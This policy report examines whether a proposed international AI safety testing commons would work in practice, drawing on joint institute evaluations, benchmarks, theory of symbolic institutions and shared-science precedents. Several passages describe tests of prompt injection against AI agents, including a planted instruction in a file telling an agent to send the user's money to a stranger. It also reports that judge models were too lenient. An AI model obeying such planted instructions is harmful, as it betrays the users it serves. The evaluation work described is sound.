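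A harder test is whether someone can reconstruct a published result. *What Does an Evaluation License?* (Qin and Tong, 2026) looked for the evidence behind a published claim about each of 124 evaluations from a fixed version of Inspect Evals. For 110 of them the evidence was incomplete, lacking, for example, the results for the systems being compared or the record of how a judge model had marked the replies. Many of the 110 would still run today, but a new run would use today's model and settings, so it couldn't confirm a result reported two years ago. The figure describes one collection at one moment, not the failure rate of benchmarks in general.

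Even with all the evidence, which model looks safer can depend on how the results are counted. One of Qin and Tong's examples is AgentDojo, which measures how often an attacker can hijack an AI agent by planting instructions in the material it reads. Under the published method, attacks succeeded about 21% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and about 27% against GPT-4o-mini. Another documented method, applied to the same runs, gives 32% and 20%, which reverses the order. Claude 3.5 had the lowest rate under both methods, at about 1%. Qin and Tong regard the second method as disputed and leave it out of their main analysis, where the order holds. Still, a buyer choosing between Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o-mini would want to know that their order depends on the counting method.

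The ministry's staff would also need to judge, without a statistician, whether a difference in scores is due to chance. Suppose chatbot A answers 160 of the 200 questions correctly and chatbot B answers 150, a difference of 5 percentage points. If staff treat the two scores as unrelated, the 95% margin of error on that difference is about 8 points, so A's lead could easily be luck. But both chatbots answered the same questions, and Abbas and colleagues recommend taking that into account. If A alone was right on 14 questions, B alone was right on 4, and they were both right or both wrong on the rest, the margin shrinks to about 4 points and the lead is probably real. This calculation requires no new testing, and a shared tool can do it for everyone, though leaderboards that print average scores without margins of error don't.

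### The institutes' joint tests

The network of national institutes that began work in San Francisco has tested models together three times. Its members confirmed a new name and mandate after meeting in San Diego in early December 2025, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. The new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, leaves out "safety", as the New Delhi Declaration did two months later.

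In the first exercise, in October and November 2024, American, British and Singaporean teams each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on three public benchmarks, one of which covers fourteen languages. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* acknowledges that two of the benchmarks were probably too easy by then to reveal much about the model. The teams used them anyway because they wanted to learn how to run a test jointly. They met every week and wrote down the choices each had made. Slides from Korea AISI, the South Korean institute, describe the need to agree on methods as the main lesson.

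*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2025) reports the second exercise, which moved on to safety in ten languages. The institutes gave two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, more than 6,000 prompts covering five kinds of harm. The Korean slides summarise the difficulties as subjective marking, imperfect translation and the limits of automatic scoring. All three recurred in the third exercise, which gives much better evidence of how large they are.

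*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes that third round, whose results the network first published in July 2025. The round tested agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. In the part Singapore led, two unnamed models each attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, including Hindi, Telugu and Kiswahili. Some tasks were plainly malicious, and the agent passed only if it refused outright. Others were harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a planted instruction, such as an order to send the user's money to a stranger. A third group was ambiguous, and a careful agent would ask for clarification or leave out sensitive details.

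The larger model passed about 46% of the tasks on average, with a range of 33% to 57% across languages. The smaller one passed about 23%. Failures included clumsiness as well as dangerous behavior. An agent failed if it refused a harmless request, and in the ambiguous group it also failed if it couldn't get its tools to work. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks went unfinished because of such tool problems. With only 156 tasks, a pass rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, and each model ran only once per language. The gap between the two models is probably real, but most of the gaps between languages are too small to rely on.

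The more useful finding for a commons is that AI judges often disagreed with human markers. Two further models judged every attempt, as did people who knew the language. The better judge disagreed with the human markers on whether an attempt had passed in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. The models were usually more lenient. In one case, the agent had to transfer money out of stolen accounts, and the judges classified the request as harmless. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The human verdicts weren't a perfect standard either, since markers sometimes disagreed with each other, for example over whether sending a patient's details to a doctor counts as a leak.

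Translation caused a different kind of error. Translators had to decide which names and fields in the agents' software tools to translate. Sometimes they translated a name in the task but left it in English in the tool, so the tool failed and the agent could lose marks for the translator's mistake.

In the cybersecurity part, teams from the UK, Australia and the EU first agreed on identical settings and then varied them. They gave two open models 119 computer-security puzzles from two public benchmarks, with ten attempts at each. Taking away a tool or rewording the instructions made no significant difference. High values of temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, lowered one model's results but didn't affect the other's. The number of attempts mattered more. On the easier benchmark, one model solved 45 of the 79 puzzles on some attempts and failed them on others,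 so a team that ran each puzzle once could easily report a different result from another team using the same setup. Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, which suggests that about five attempts per puzzle are enough.

Singapore ran its part on Project Moonshot, its counterpart to Inspect and a companion to AI Verify, the country's wider testing programme. The cybersecurity teams used Inspect. Most of the problems came from the inputs the teams gave the software and from who marked the outputs, rather than from the tools themselves. A small ministry would have to handle both the inputs and the marking itself.

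### Other shared tests

*AILuminate* is a safety benchmark from the MLCommons consortium. Members of its working group described the first version in IEEE Spectrum in April 2024. That version covered only English-speaking users in Western Europe and North America, because most of the existing material covered them. The members estimated that a human rating often costs tens of dollars per reply and that a full test might have tens of thousands of prompts, so thoroughly marking one model by hand would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. They therefore planned to have specialised models do most of the marking and people do spot checks. The joint tests suggest that this approach is least reliable in languages with less training data.

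MLCommons condenses the results into a grade so that officials can read them without training. This is helpful, but a grade of "Good" does not mean that a model is safe enough for an official's purposes. The French report card in MLCommons' *Llama 3.1 405B Instruct* rates the model "Good" overall, which is the middle of five grades. Scores run from 0 (best) to 100 (worst), and the boundaries between grades depend on the type of harm because each scale is centred on a reference point. A score of 20 would count as "Good" for advice on weapons of mass destruction but only "Fair" for hate speech.

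*Model Risk Bench* is the newest of these tools. NVIDIA released it on 1 December 2026 with Microsoft and other partners in the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry coalition that NVIDIA introduced in July and that moved to the Linux Foundation in September. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the suite contains shared definitions of risk, tests, and methods for retraining a model to fix the weaknesses the tests find. The retraining methods make it more useful to developers than a test alone. Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking company, has already built the definitions into its public safety index, which also checks that a model still answers legitimate requests. But several of the alliance partners build or sell AI models, so they are helping to decide what counts as a risk in products like their own.

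Neither of these was designed around the ministry's languages. The *African Trust and Safety LLM Benchmark*, published in July 2026, comes closer to what it needs. The GSMA, which represents mobile phone operators, and Zindi, a platform for data-science competitions, invited people across Africa to try to make language models misbehave in African languages. They received more than 42,000 submissions and kept 4,216 after validation. According to tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages*, a third of the tests are in Swahili and a fifth in Hausa, followed by Yoruba, Igbo, Zulu, Afrikaans, Amharic and Akan. Akan's share is 3.2%, or about 135 tests, which is enough to reveal a serious weakness but too few to rank two similar models.

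The organisers published no scores for any model, so a buyer in Nairobi can't look up which chatbot is safest in Swahili until someone runs the tests. The low acceptance rate is mildly encouraging because it suggests that the reviewers did reject submissions. Native speakers wrote the prompts, so the benchmark avoids some of the translation problems the institutes had.

Those problems can be dangerous outside the laboratory. At the launch of the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave the example of a pregnant woman whose waters have broken. The local expression translates literally as "thrown away water", and a health chatbot that misunderstands it could miss an emergency. The network's founders include CeRAI in Madras, Digital Futures Lab in India and ITS Rio in Brazil. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching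 the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) lists five projects planned for the network's first year, including multilingual benchmarks and guidelines for governments that buy AI. The guidelines would help the ministry directly because they link testing to purchasing. CeRAI's head, Balaraman Ravindran, warned at the launch that several such networks were starting at once and ought to coordinate rather than compete.

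| Resource | Who makes it | What a user gets | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inspect** | UK AI Security Institute | Software for running tests | Apollo Research, METR, government institutes |
| **Project Moonshot** | Singapore | Software for running tests | The network's third joint exercise |
| **AILuminate** | MLCommons | A benchmark and public grades | The network's second joint exercise |
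| **Model Risk Bench** | NVIDIA, Microsoft and partners | Risk definitions, tests and retraining methods | Its definitions feed Artificial Analysis's safety index |
| **African benchmark** | GSMA and Zindi | 4,216 tests in eight languages | No model scores published at launch |

### What a catalogue entry tells a buyer

The ministry's staff would probably find these tools in a catalogue, most obviously the OECD's. OECD's *Inspect*, the catalogue's entry for the software of that name, describes what the tool does and notes that it is free to use. It also calls the maker the UK AI Safety Institute, a name the institute dropped in February 2025. The old name is harmless, but equally old information about which version works or who maintains the tool would not be, and readers of the catalogue can't easily tell what is out of date.

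Anyone may submit a tool, and the OECD's secretariat reviews submissions before it publishes them. But a general review can't show whether a tool will work in the ministry's languages or on its benefit rules. The OECD also lets users attach accounts of how a tool worked for them. These could serve as quality control if enough people wrote them and some reported disappointing results. The call for tools that ROOST and others ran with the OECD gave no selection criteria.

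A catalogue of untested tools misleads its least expert users most, because they can't test the tools themselves. When staff at the British and American institutes distrusted a test, they read the code and ran trials before using it. A ministry with no engineers sees only an official-looking page and a number. A test that runs smoothly but gives inflated scores is worse for the ministry than one that crashes, because nothing shows that it's wrong. Suppose that 60 of the chatbot's 200 answers about child benefit are wrong and a judge model passes half of them. The ministry then sees a score of 85% when the true one is 70%, and trusts the product more than it did before testing. In the joint exercise, the judge models' marks differed most from the human markers' in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so this error is most likely in some of the countries that a commons is supposed to help.

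The ministry can protect itself by having a caseworker mark fifty of the replies by hand, without seeing the model's marks, and then comparing the two sets. If they disagree on more than a few replies, the ministry should not use the automatic score until someone has fixed the marking guidance. This check takes perhaps a day and no programming. But somebody has to tell the ministry to do it, and a catalogue entry that lists a tool's purpose and licence usually doesn't include that instruction.

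## How can a working commons be told from a symbolic one?

A commons that helps the social affairs ministry can look much the same from the outside as one that doesn't. Both have a website, a list of tools, a secretariat and a photograph of ministers at the launch. A *symbolic institution* is a body that exists formally and signals concern but changes little of what its members do. Most of the evidence that a commons is symbolic is in places outsiders rarely look, such as a ministry's purchasing files.

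### Why governments create bodies that do little

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations adopt structures other people expect them to have, because the structures themselves earn approval, and keep them separate from their daily work. This separation is usually called decoupling. Suppose the ministry adds a box marked "safety test completed" to its purchasing form, and staff tick it after the minister has already chosen the chatbot. This can happen without anyone being cynical. The auditor sees a tick, the vendor gets its contract, and the staff avoid a test they don't know how to interpret.

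Radoslav Dimitrov, who studies environmental politics, argues in his account of "empty institutions" that states may deliberately prefer a body that cannot act, because it lets them answer calls for action without limiting what they do.

The political scientist Julia Gray (2018) doubts that states often set up organisations they expect to fail. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, she argues that they would be unlikely to rent a building and hire staff for such an organisation, let alone do so repeatedly. Her example is CARICOM, a Caribbean trade organisation with its secretariat in Georgetown, Guyana. Guyana was relatively prosperous when Georgetown was chosen, and the choice honoured its prime minister's part in founding the organisation. The city later became poor and violent, and the secretariat struggled to fill its senior posts. Gray's argument is reasonable for organisations with offices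 and payrolls, but it is weaker for a voluntary platform, because a government gives up almost nothing by endorsing one that it expects to do nothing.

How to fix an empty commons depends on why it is empty. More money will help if the staff can't keep up with the work, but if the members prefer the commons empty, money will pay for more meetings without fixing the problem. Gray (2026), in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, a policy brief for the United Nations University, advises reformers to find out which problem they have before they redesign anything.

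### How often it happens

In a 2018 study, Gray classified 70 international economic organisations that aimed at free trade among their members as alive, dead or "zombie" in each year between 1948 and 2013. She counted an organisation as dead in any year when the standard yearbook of international organisations left it out or listed it as inactive. For the others, she used a model that predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies, the distance between them and features such as a common language. An organisation was alive if it met at least once a year and its members traded at least as much as predicted. It was a zombie if it still showed signs of activity but its members traded less than predicted.

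About 52% were alive, nearly 38% were zombies and about 10% were dead. Of the bodies still active on paper, roughly two in five fell short of even this modest standard.

Gray acknowledges that the measure is blunt. Countries can trade heavily for reasons unrelated to the organisation, and an organisation can do good work outside trade. ECOWAS, the West African economic community, achieved little trade liberalisation but became an important peacekeeper. Still, her classification agrees closely with three other attempts to rate such organisations. Her cases had secretariats and budgets, however, so her percentages don't apply directly to a light platform for AI testing tools.

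Gray also found that living organisations tended to have secretariats in cities where people wanted to work, which she measured by the hardship pay that the US State Department sets for each city. Their officials also had more freedom to act without asking member states. This freedom may partly be a result of success, since states could be more willing to trust officials who already do well. The link with location seems harder to explain this way, and it suggests that recruiting good people matters a great deal, which is a concern for a commons that depends on volunteers.

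### Five tests

Gray could judge her organisations by trade because they all aimed to increase it. A safety commons exists so that people check AI systems better than they otherwise would, and act on what they find. That purpose gives five tests. The first is whether results change decisions. The second is whether somebody has run the tool on a real system, since there is no result to act on until they have. The third is whether the tool works outside the laboratory that made it, since otherwise other people can't run it. The fourth is whether someone has the time to repair it, since otherwise it won't go on working. The fifth is whether people could have done the same things without the commons, since it deserves credit only for what they couldn't.

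| Test | Indicator | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Outsiders can run the tools** | An unconnected team tries ten tools chosen at random, using only the public instructions | Fewer than half give a usable result within two working days each |
| **Paid staff maintain them** | Funded posts for the coming year, and the time staff take to answer fault reports | No funded post, or serious faults unanswered after three months |
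| **The intended users use them** | Organisations without their own testers that ran a tool on a real system in the past year | After two years, only the makers and other specialists have done so |
| **Results have changed a decision** | Dated records of a purchase, release or rule that changed because of a result | No such record after thirty uses |
| **The commons adds something** | A comparison with what users could already get free elsewhere | Users could do the same work just as well without it |

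The cut-offs are debatable, and easier ones might be reasonable for a small commons. Setting them before the results come in matters more than their exact values, because afterwards almost any number can be described as an encouraging start.

A tool can do well on one test and badly on another. In autumn 2025, Inspect Evals had users inside two government institutes but too little money for upkeep, so it would have failed the maintenance test. Counting its users that autumn would not have shown that the money was about to run out.

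Download figures can also overstate use, because they include automated systems that fetch the same software every night and people who open it once and give up. If a commons is meant for countries with few resources, well-equipped laboratories are welcome but aren't the intended users. One ministry using the tools to test a chatbot it is about to buy is better evidence of a working commons than ten thousand downloads.

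Whether test results change decisions is the hardest criterion to meet and probably the hardest to fake. Not every result has to change a decision, since testing a good chatbot before buying it is still worthwhile. But suppose one chatbot in five has a serious fault and the test catches half of those faults. Each use then has a 10% chance of finding a reason to reject the product or demand a repair, and the chance of thirty uses in a row without finding one is about 4%. If thirty ministries have run the test and none has rejected a product or demanded a repair, then probably either the test is too easy or the ministries are ignoring the results.

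Dates help to show when a test was only a formality. A test that staff ran in March can't have influenced a contract that the minister signed in January. It also helps if the ministry writes down beforehand what score would make it cancel a purchase, because otherwise a cancellation may have been due more to the budget than to the test.

A commons adds little by listing Inspect in a catalogue, since people can already find it with a search engine. It would add a good deal by offering a version of a test in the ministry's own languages, an engineer who answers the phone, or a warning that a particular test gives inflated scores.

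A commons that fails these tests isn't always symbolic. If its tools don't run because nobody has repaired them, a modest grant might fix the problem. A stronger sign of a symbolic commons is that its tools work and its staff are in post, but its own member governments still buy AI systems exactly as they did before. Better software won't fix this problem, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling, a gap between formal structure and actual practice.

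### Indicators that flatter

Publicity for a commons usually relies on numbers that are easy to collect. A count of endorsers, such as the 22 governments that CPPR reported behind the Trusted AI Commons, measures willingness to sign, and a count of listed tools measures how many people submitted one. Both numbers tend to rise whatever happens, because governments rarely withdraw a signature and a tool that stopped working two years ago is still counted.

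All G20 members complied with a 2023 commitment on AI that required them only to promote cooperation and discussion. At their summit in New Delhi, G20 leaders undertook to "promote international cooperation and further discussions on international governance for AI". For the *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report*, Raina and Batra (2024) worked with the G20 Research Group to check what each of the 20 members had done over the following thirteen months. A member scored +1 if it had promoted both cooperation and discussion, 0 for cooperation alone and −1 for neither. All 20 scored +1.

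Under the scoring rules, verbal affirmation and participation in an international organisation count as cooperation. Argentina's evidence includes a seminar on web accessibility and AI, a regional conference on AI and digital sovereignty, and a United Nations resolution that the General Assembly adopted by consensus. Britain, which had built a national testing institute, gets the same score as a country that held seminars, so the score can't help anyone who wants to know where AI systems get tested. The problem is the promise rather than the scoring, because the leaders had promised only to talk, which was so easy that no member failed.

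The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in Beijing in November, is a newer and considerably stricter index. It grades 24 countries on 22 indicators of readiness, from S at the top to D. One indicator, on evaluation resources, covers whether people in the country have published a safety benchmark or testing tool, whether they have published a dataset, and whether anyone updates them. It also covers joint evaluations with other countries, a public evaluation platform, and foreign institutions' use of the country's benchmarks or datasets.

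These questions are more useful than a count of tools, because an A requires maintenance, which rules out abandoned benchmarks, and an S requires use abroad. Across the four indicators on technical safety and evaluation, only 34% of grades were S or A, which the index treats as signs of "relatively stable arrangements".

Still, a country can get an A without a single foreign user, for instance by maintaining one benchmark and running a government testing platform. Even an S doesn't require anyone to have acted on a result. On another indicator, which covers training and public tools, a country can reach S by offering and updating tools, whether or not anyone uses them. The same publication nonetheless lists "actual use, maintenance and updating of tools" among the outcomes of capacity building. But its grades are based on public documents, which are much more likely to record a launch than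 a cancelled purchase.

The writers also have some stake in the subject. Some of them are from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which publishes its own safety benchmark, and China is one of the 24 countries. But the criteria are public, so others can check the grades, and the writers chose not to combine them into a ranking.

### The tests applied to the Global Partnership on AI

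The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) is a good test case because its time as a separate body is over. OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* dates its launch to 2020, with 15 founding members, including Canada, France, India, Japan, the United States and the EU. It brought governments together with experts from universities, companies and civil society to promote responsible AI. In July 2024 it merged with the OECD's work on AI and kept its name.

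GPAI had paid staff. According to its merger plan (GPAI, 2024), members were contributing €54,000 each to a secretariat at the OECD, while Canada, France and Japan paid for expert centres in Montreal, Paris and Tokyo. But the secretariat depended on an agreement between Canada, France and the OECD that was due to end in December 2023. Talks on a replacement failed, and members extended the arrangement by six months while a working group looked for a solution. GPAI's executive council approved the merger plan on 26 June 2024, four days before the extension ran out. Ministers had two days to object, and a failure to respond counted as approval.

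The record is mixed on whether GPAI added anything. The OECD already had a working party on AI and its own network of AI experts. According to the plan, the merger would reduce duplication and avoid "two separate but overlapping Secretariats", which is close to an admission that some work was being done twice. But GPAI let countries outside the OECD, such as India and Serbia, serve as chair, and the merged body treats all members equally, whether or not they belong to the OECD. So GPAI probably contributed more by bringing countries together than by building tools.

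Neither document identifies a GPAI tool that an outsider could run, but a governance plan wouldn't necessarily list one, so this test remains unresolved. So do the tests on use and on decisions. OECD's account gives 46 member countries and more than 500 experts, but no figure for users. The merger plan sets out how staff should produce a report, from outline to publication, and how they should run an event or update a database, but it includes no step for finding out whether anyone used the result. To settle the matter, somebody would have to ask ministries which GPAI work they had relied on, and then look for traces of it in their rules and contracts.

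GPAI therefore barely passes on paid staff, and it is doubtful whether it passes on what it added. This evidence is not enough to call it either symbolic or a success. Its growth from 15 members to 46 countries and the EU is less impressive than it looks, because part of that growth came from the merger, which made every OECD country a member at once.

### The case for a body that does little

The best argument for patience comes from the history of the OECD. Its predecessor, the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation, began in 1948 to administer the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for rebuilding Europe. It was busy and important for several years, but it lost its purpose as the aid wound down in the 1950s, and negotiations over a European free trade area failed. Anyone who judged it by its output in 1958 might have closed it. But members kept meeting, and in 1961 they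 turned it into the OECD, with new work on economic policy, statistics and development aid.

Gray uses this case to argue that stagnation can be "politically useful dormancy". A quiet organisation can fairly cheaply preserve its legal authority, its records and its members' habits of working together, and members can revive it when politics changes. Officials who have met twice a year know whom to call in a crisis. A serious AI accident could change governments' minds within a week. If a commons already had a secretariat and a list of contacts, governments could give it money and a harder job much faster than they could negotiate a new body.

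This defence works better for old bodies than for new ones. The European organisation had experience and authority to preserve from years of work. A commons that has never repaired a tool or helped a ministry has little to preserve except its contacts. People also tell the European story because it ended well. Many of Gray's zombie organisations kept their offices open too, and one revival can't show how many of them became active again. The Arab Maghreb Union, a North African trade organisation, went eighteen years without a full meeting before its members gathered again in 2012. A dormant commons can also do some harm if a government points to its membership when asked what it is doing about AI testing.

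A run of meetings without results may mean stagnation or preparation, and Gray advises comparing an organisation with its own past over several periods. A new commons has no past, so its founders need to publish dated targets in advance, such as one paid maintainer within a year and five ministries running tests within two. Even before there are results, the secretariat of a slow but genuine commons takes visible steps, such as advertising a job, signing a contract for repairs, or removing a tool from the catalogue because it failed a trial.

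Another way to tell is to look at the requests for help a commons receives. If they are piling up, people want the commons and it lacks staff, but if none arrive, more staff won't help much. The ministry could check by asking for help with a test in its two languages. A working commons might reply that both its engineers are busy until June, which would be disappointing, but it would be a worse sign if the reply were an invitation to speak at the next summit.

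Gray found that zombie organisations often rename themselves in the hope of a fresh start. Economic cooperation in Central Asia went through five such changes in about twenty years. If a commons misses its deadlines and its members rename and relaunch it but still hire no staff, they are probably satisfied with a symbolic commons.

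## What made earlier shared scientific infrastructure succeed or fail?

A new commons has no track record, but scientists have shared tests, data and software for decades. Four earlier cases resemble parts of a safety commons: a test for search engines, archives of protein and gene data, a network that shares influenza viruses, and a programme that gave free software to cancer centres. The cancer software programme closed in 2012, and the other three still exist. The four differ in what people shared and why, who paid, who checked the quality, and what most threatened their survival.

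### TREC, the shared test for search engines

In the late 1980s Gerard Salton tried to persuade the database company Dialog to adopt the statistical methods he had developed for searching text. Dialog hesitated because nobody had tried them on a large collection. Researchers were mostly testing on 12,000 documents or fewer and had no standard way to compare their systems. In 1992 NIST, the American standards institute, set out to fix both problems with the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC). The defence research agency DARPA had paid for a collection of about 750,000 documents, and Donna Harman of NIST persuaded the agency to let other researchers use it. *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010) tells this history and estimates what the programme was worth.

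A test collection consists of documents, a list of questions, and a record of which documents are relevant to each question. The record is the expensive part. At a minute per document, one person would need about six years of full-time work to check 750,000 documents against a single question. TREC avoided this with *pooling*, which the Cambridge computer scientist Karen Spärck Jones had proposed in the 1970s. It works as follows:

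1. NIST gives every participant the same documents and questions. Each participant runs its own search system and returns a ranked list of documents for every question.
2. NIST takes the top 100 documents from each list and merges them into one pool. With 25 systems, the pool for a question can't exceed 2,500 documents, and it is usually much smaller because the systems find many of the same ones.
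3. Assessors, often retired intelligence analysts, read everything in the pool and mark each document as relevant or irrelevant.
4. Documents outside the pool count as irrelevant.
5. NIST scores every list against these judgments.

The usual score is higher when a system puts relevant documents near the top. Suppose the assessors find four relevant documents for a question, and a system ranks three of them first, second and fifth but misses the other one. At each relevant document in the ranking, NIST calculates the share of documents up to that point that are relevant, which gives 1/1, 2/2 and 3/5. The missed document counts as 0. The average of 1, 1, 0.6 and 0 is 0.65, and the system's overall score is the mean of these averages across all the questions.

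Pooling can miss relevant documents that none of the systems ranked highly, and a better system that finds them later gets no credit. It therefore works best when many different systems take part. Assessors also disagree about what is relevant. Ellen Voorhees of NIST reported in 2000 that using different assessors' judgments changed the systems' scores but hardly changed their ranking. The social affairs ministry could therefore probably rely on a shared test to show which of two chatbots is better. But it also needs to know whether the better one is good enough, and that depends on the score, which varies with the assessor.

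TREC participants had good reasons to contribute. They got a fair comparison with their rivals, and their results helped build the answer key, which improved the test for everyone. They also met every November to discuss what had worked and what hadn't. According to NIST's *Using Challenge Problems to Drive Technology*, IBM later wrote that what it learned at TREC had improved its products.

NIST and its partners spent about $29 million on TREC between 1991 and 2009, or roughly $1.5 million a year. Rowe and colleagues estimated that each dollar brought researchers $3.35 to $5.07 in benefits. They asked people who worked on search what TREC's resources were worth to them, and discounted costs and benefits at 7% a year. The lower figure includes only the benefits American respondents reported, and the higher one also includes an estimate for other American researchers, extrapolated from those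 responses.

These figures are probably too high. NIST commissioned the study, and 91 of the 93 American respondents had used TREC's test collections, so most of them had some reason to value the programme highly. But even if they reported twice its true value, the lower estimate would still be about $1.70 for each dollar.

The study's separate claim that TREC saved American internet users up to 3.15 billion hours is much weaker, because it relies on researchers' guesses that TREC was responsible for 32% of the improvement in web search between 1999 and 2009. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, told the study team that TREC had mattered less to web search from the early 2000s, because its collections had not kept up in size with those that search companies used.

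Varian's point also shows that the main threat to TREC was becoming outdated. NIST therefore regularly replaced old tests with new ones, on topics such as spam filtering, legal documents and genetics. The number of participating organisations rose from 25 in 1992 to 117 in 2005, then fell to 56 in 2008. Part of the fall came when two large tests ended, on question answering and genetics, so it doesn't necessarily mean that researchers had lost interest.

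Other groups copied the format, and in 2008 an Indian forum began building shared test collections for Indian languages. The forum's work is fairly close to what the ministry needs, and it didn't require NIST to have expertise in those languages.

### How journals made data sharing routine

The Protein Data Bank began in 1971 at Brookhaven National Laboratory with seven structures. A structure lists the positions of the atoms in a protein, which can take years to determine. Depositing structures was voluntary at first, and many researchers preferred to withhold theirs so they could publish further papers before their rivals did.

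Leading crystallographers campaigned for a rule, and in 1989 the International Union of Crystallography issued guidelines asking authors to deposit their structures when they published. As a compromise, authors could keep the atomic positions private for up to a year. By the early 1990s most of the relevant journals required a deposit number before printing a paper, and a major American funder of this research had adopted the guidelines. In 1998 *Nature* and *Science* ended the one-year delay for their authors. From 2008 the archive also required the experimental measurements behind each new structure determined by crystallography.

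These rules worked because journals applied them when researchers most wanted something from the journals. A researcher couldn't publish without the number, and filling in a form takes much less time than finding a structure. Researchers didn't have to be generous or expect any benefit from the archive to comply.

The archive held about 500 structures at the end of 1990 and more than 10,000 by late 1999. It passed 100,000 in 2014 and 200,000 in 2023. Better X-ray sources and computers also contributed to this growth by making structures much faster to find. But without the rules, many of the new structures would probably have stayed in the laboratories that found them.

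GenBank, the American archive of DNA sequences, opened in 1982 with 606 sequences and almost failed because it was short of staff. Its staff copied sequences out of printed journals, and by the mid-1980s they were more than a year behind. The solution was to shift this work to the papers' authors. *Nucleic Acids Research* made deposit a condition of publication in 1988, other journals followed, and new software let researchers submit sequences themselves. In 1996 the leaders of the Human Genome Project agreed to release long stretches of new sequence within 24 hours, before anyone had written a paper. By the end of 2000 GenBank held about 10 million sequences, although faster sequencing machines also explain much of that growth.

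Governments pay for both archives. The US National Institutes of Health runs GenBank as part of its medical library, while the Protein Data Bank relies on research grants and on partner organisations in Europe and Japan. Both archives exchange data with partners abroad, so a sequence deposited in Europe or Japan also appears in GenBank. Each sequence archive holds a full copy of the data, unlike the federated catalogue planned for the Trusted AI Commons.

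The Protein Data Bank checks submissions more strictly than GenBank, which holds genetic sequences. Its staff check whether a structure is chemically plausible and fits the measurements. In 2007 other crystallographers challenged a structure partly because its deposited data looked wrong, and the university involved later concluded that about a dozen structures from the same researcher were probably fabricated. GenBank mainly checks that a record is complete and in the right format. Usually only the original submitter can change a record, so a mislabelled sequence can mislead other people for years. A safety commons that accepted test results from anyone would need contributors to deposit the model's actual replies with the score, much as crystallographers deposit their data with a structure.

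### Influenza viruses and the price of sharing

Journals cannot make a health ministry share its virus samples, so the influenza network needed another reason for governments to do so. Since 1952, national laboratories have sent samples to a few specialist centres, which study how the virus is changing. The World Health Organization (WHO) uses their findings to advise manufacturers on which strains to put in the next vaccine. WHO's *Global Influenza Surveillance and Response System (GISRS)* credits the network with fostering trust for more than half a century, but that trust broke down in 2007.

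Indonesia, one of the countries worst hit by H5N1 bird flu, stopped sending virus samples around the start of that year after learning that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. The health minister objected that Indonesia was giving away the virus and would then have to buy the vaccine, if it could get any. Scientists elsewhere could no longer properly track how the virus was changing in a country where it was killing people, which weakened the warning system for everyone.

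Governments took four years to agree on an answer, the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework of 2011. A manufacturer that wants samples now signs a contract with WHO and promises something in return, such as a share of its pandemic vaccine for free or at a lower price. Companies that use the network also contribute a total of about $28 million a year, roughly half of what the network cost to run in 2010. So the framework gives poorer countries a reason to share samples and gives the network an income that doesn't depend on donors.

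But the framework covers only influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic, and its contracts apply to physical samples. Scientists can increasingly work from a genetic sequence, which a company can download without signing anything. This has made sequence databases much more important.

The best known of these is GISAID, which opened in 2008. GenBank lets anyone use its data anonymously, so some countries feared that others would publish or profit from their work first. GISAID requires users to register, credit the laboratories that supplied the data, and not pass the data on. Governments that distrusted open archives accepted these terms, and during the COVID-19 pandemic laboratories sent it more than 15 million coronavirus genomes.

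GISAID's problems have been with governance. In 2009 a dispute with the Swiss institute that hosted its data forced it to move. In March 2023 it suspended several scientists who had analysed Chinese data from the Wuhan market linked to early COVID-19 cases. GISAID said they had broken its rules on working with the people who supplied data, which the scientists denied. A month later *Science* published an investigation that questioned how GISAID was run and how it treated users who criticised it. Its access rules had probably persuaded many countries to share data, but users who thought GISAID applied those rules unfairly had no independent body to appeal to. Ostrom's principles include quick ways to settle disputes and overseers who answer to users, and GISAID seems to have been weak on both.

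Governments are now trying to write a similar bargain for other diseases. WHO's members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025 but postponed the hardest part, an annex on sharing pathogens and the resulting benefits. The agreement can't be ratified until they settle the annex, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Ebola-Epidemie im Kongo* (2026). They missed their first target of May 2026. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports "significant progress" in a ninth round of talks, which ended on 13 November 2026. Three more sessions are due between January and March, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target.

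KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026) reports that wealthy countries accept that 20% of the vaccines made in a pandemic emergency should go to WHO, but oppose making users sign a contract before they see pathogen data. They argue that this would slow research when speed matters most. Chinese scientists put the coronavirus genome in a public database in early January 2020, which helped researchers design vaccines quickly.

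Many poorer countries want binding contracts with drug companies first. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that calls for these contracts dominated the regional groups' opening statements in September. Down To Earth's *Civil society, scientists raise alarm over safety gaps in WHO pandemic pact* (2026) describes a letter in which civil society groups attacked an earlier draft for letting companies choose which benefits to offer.

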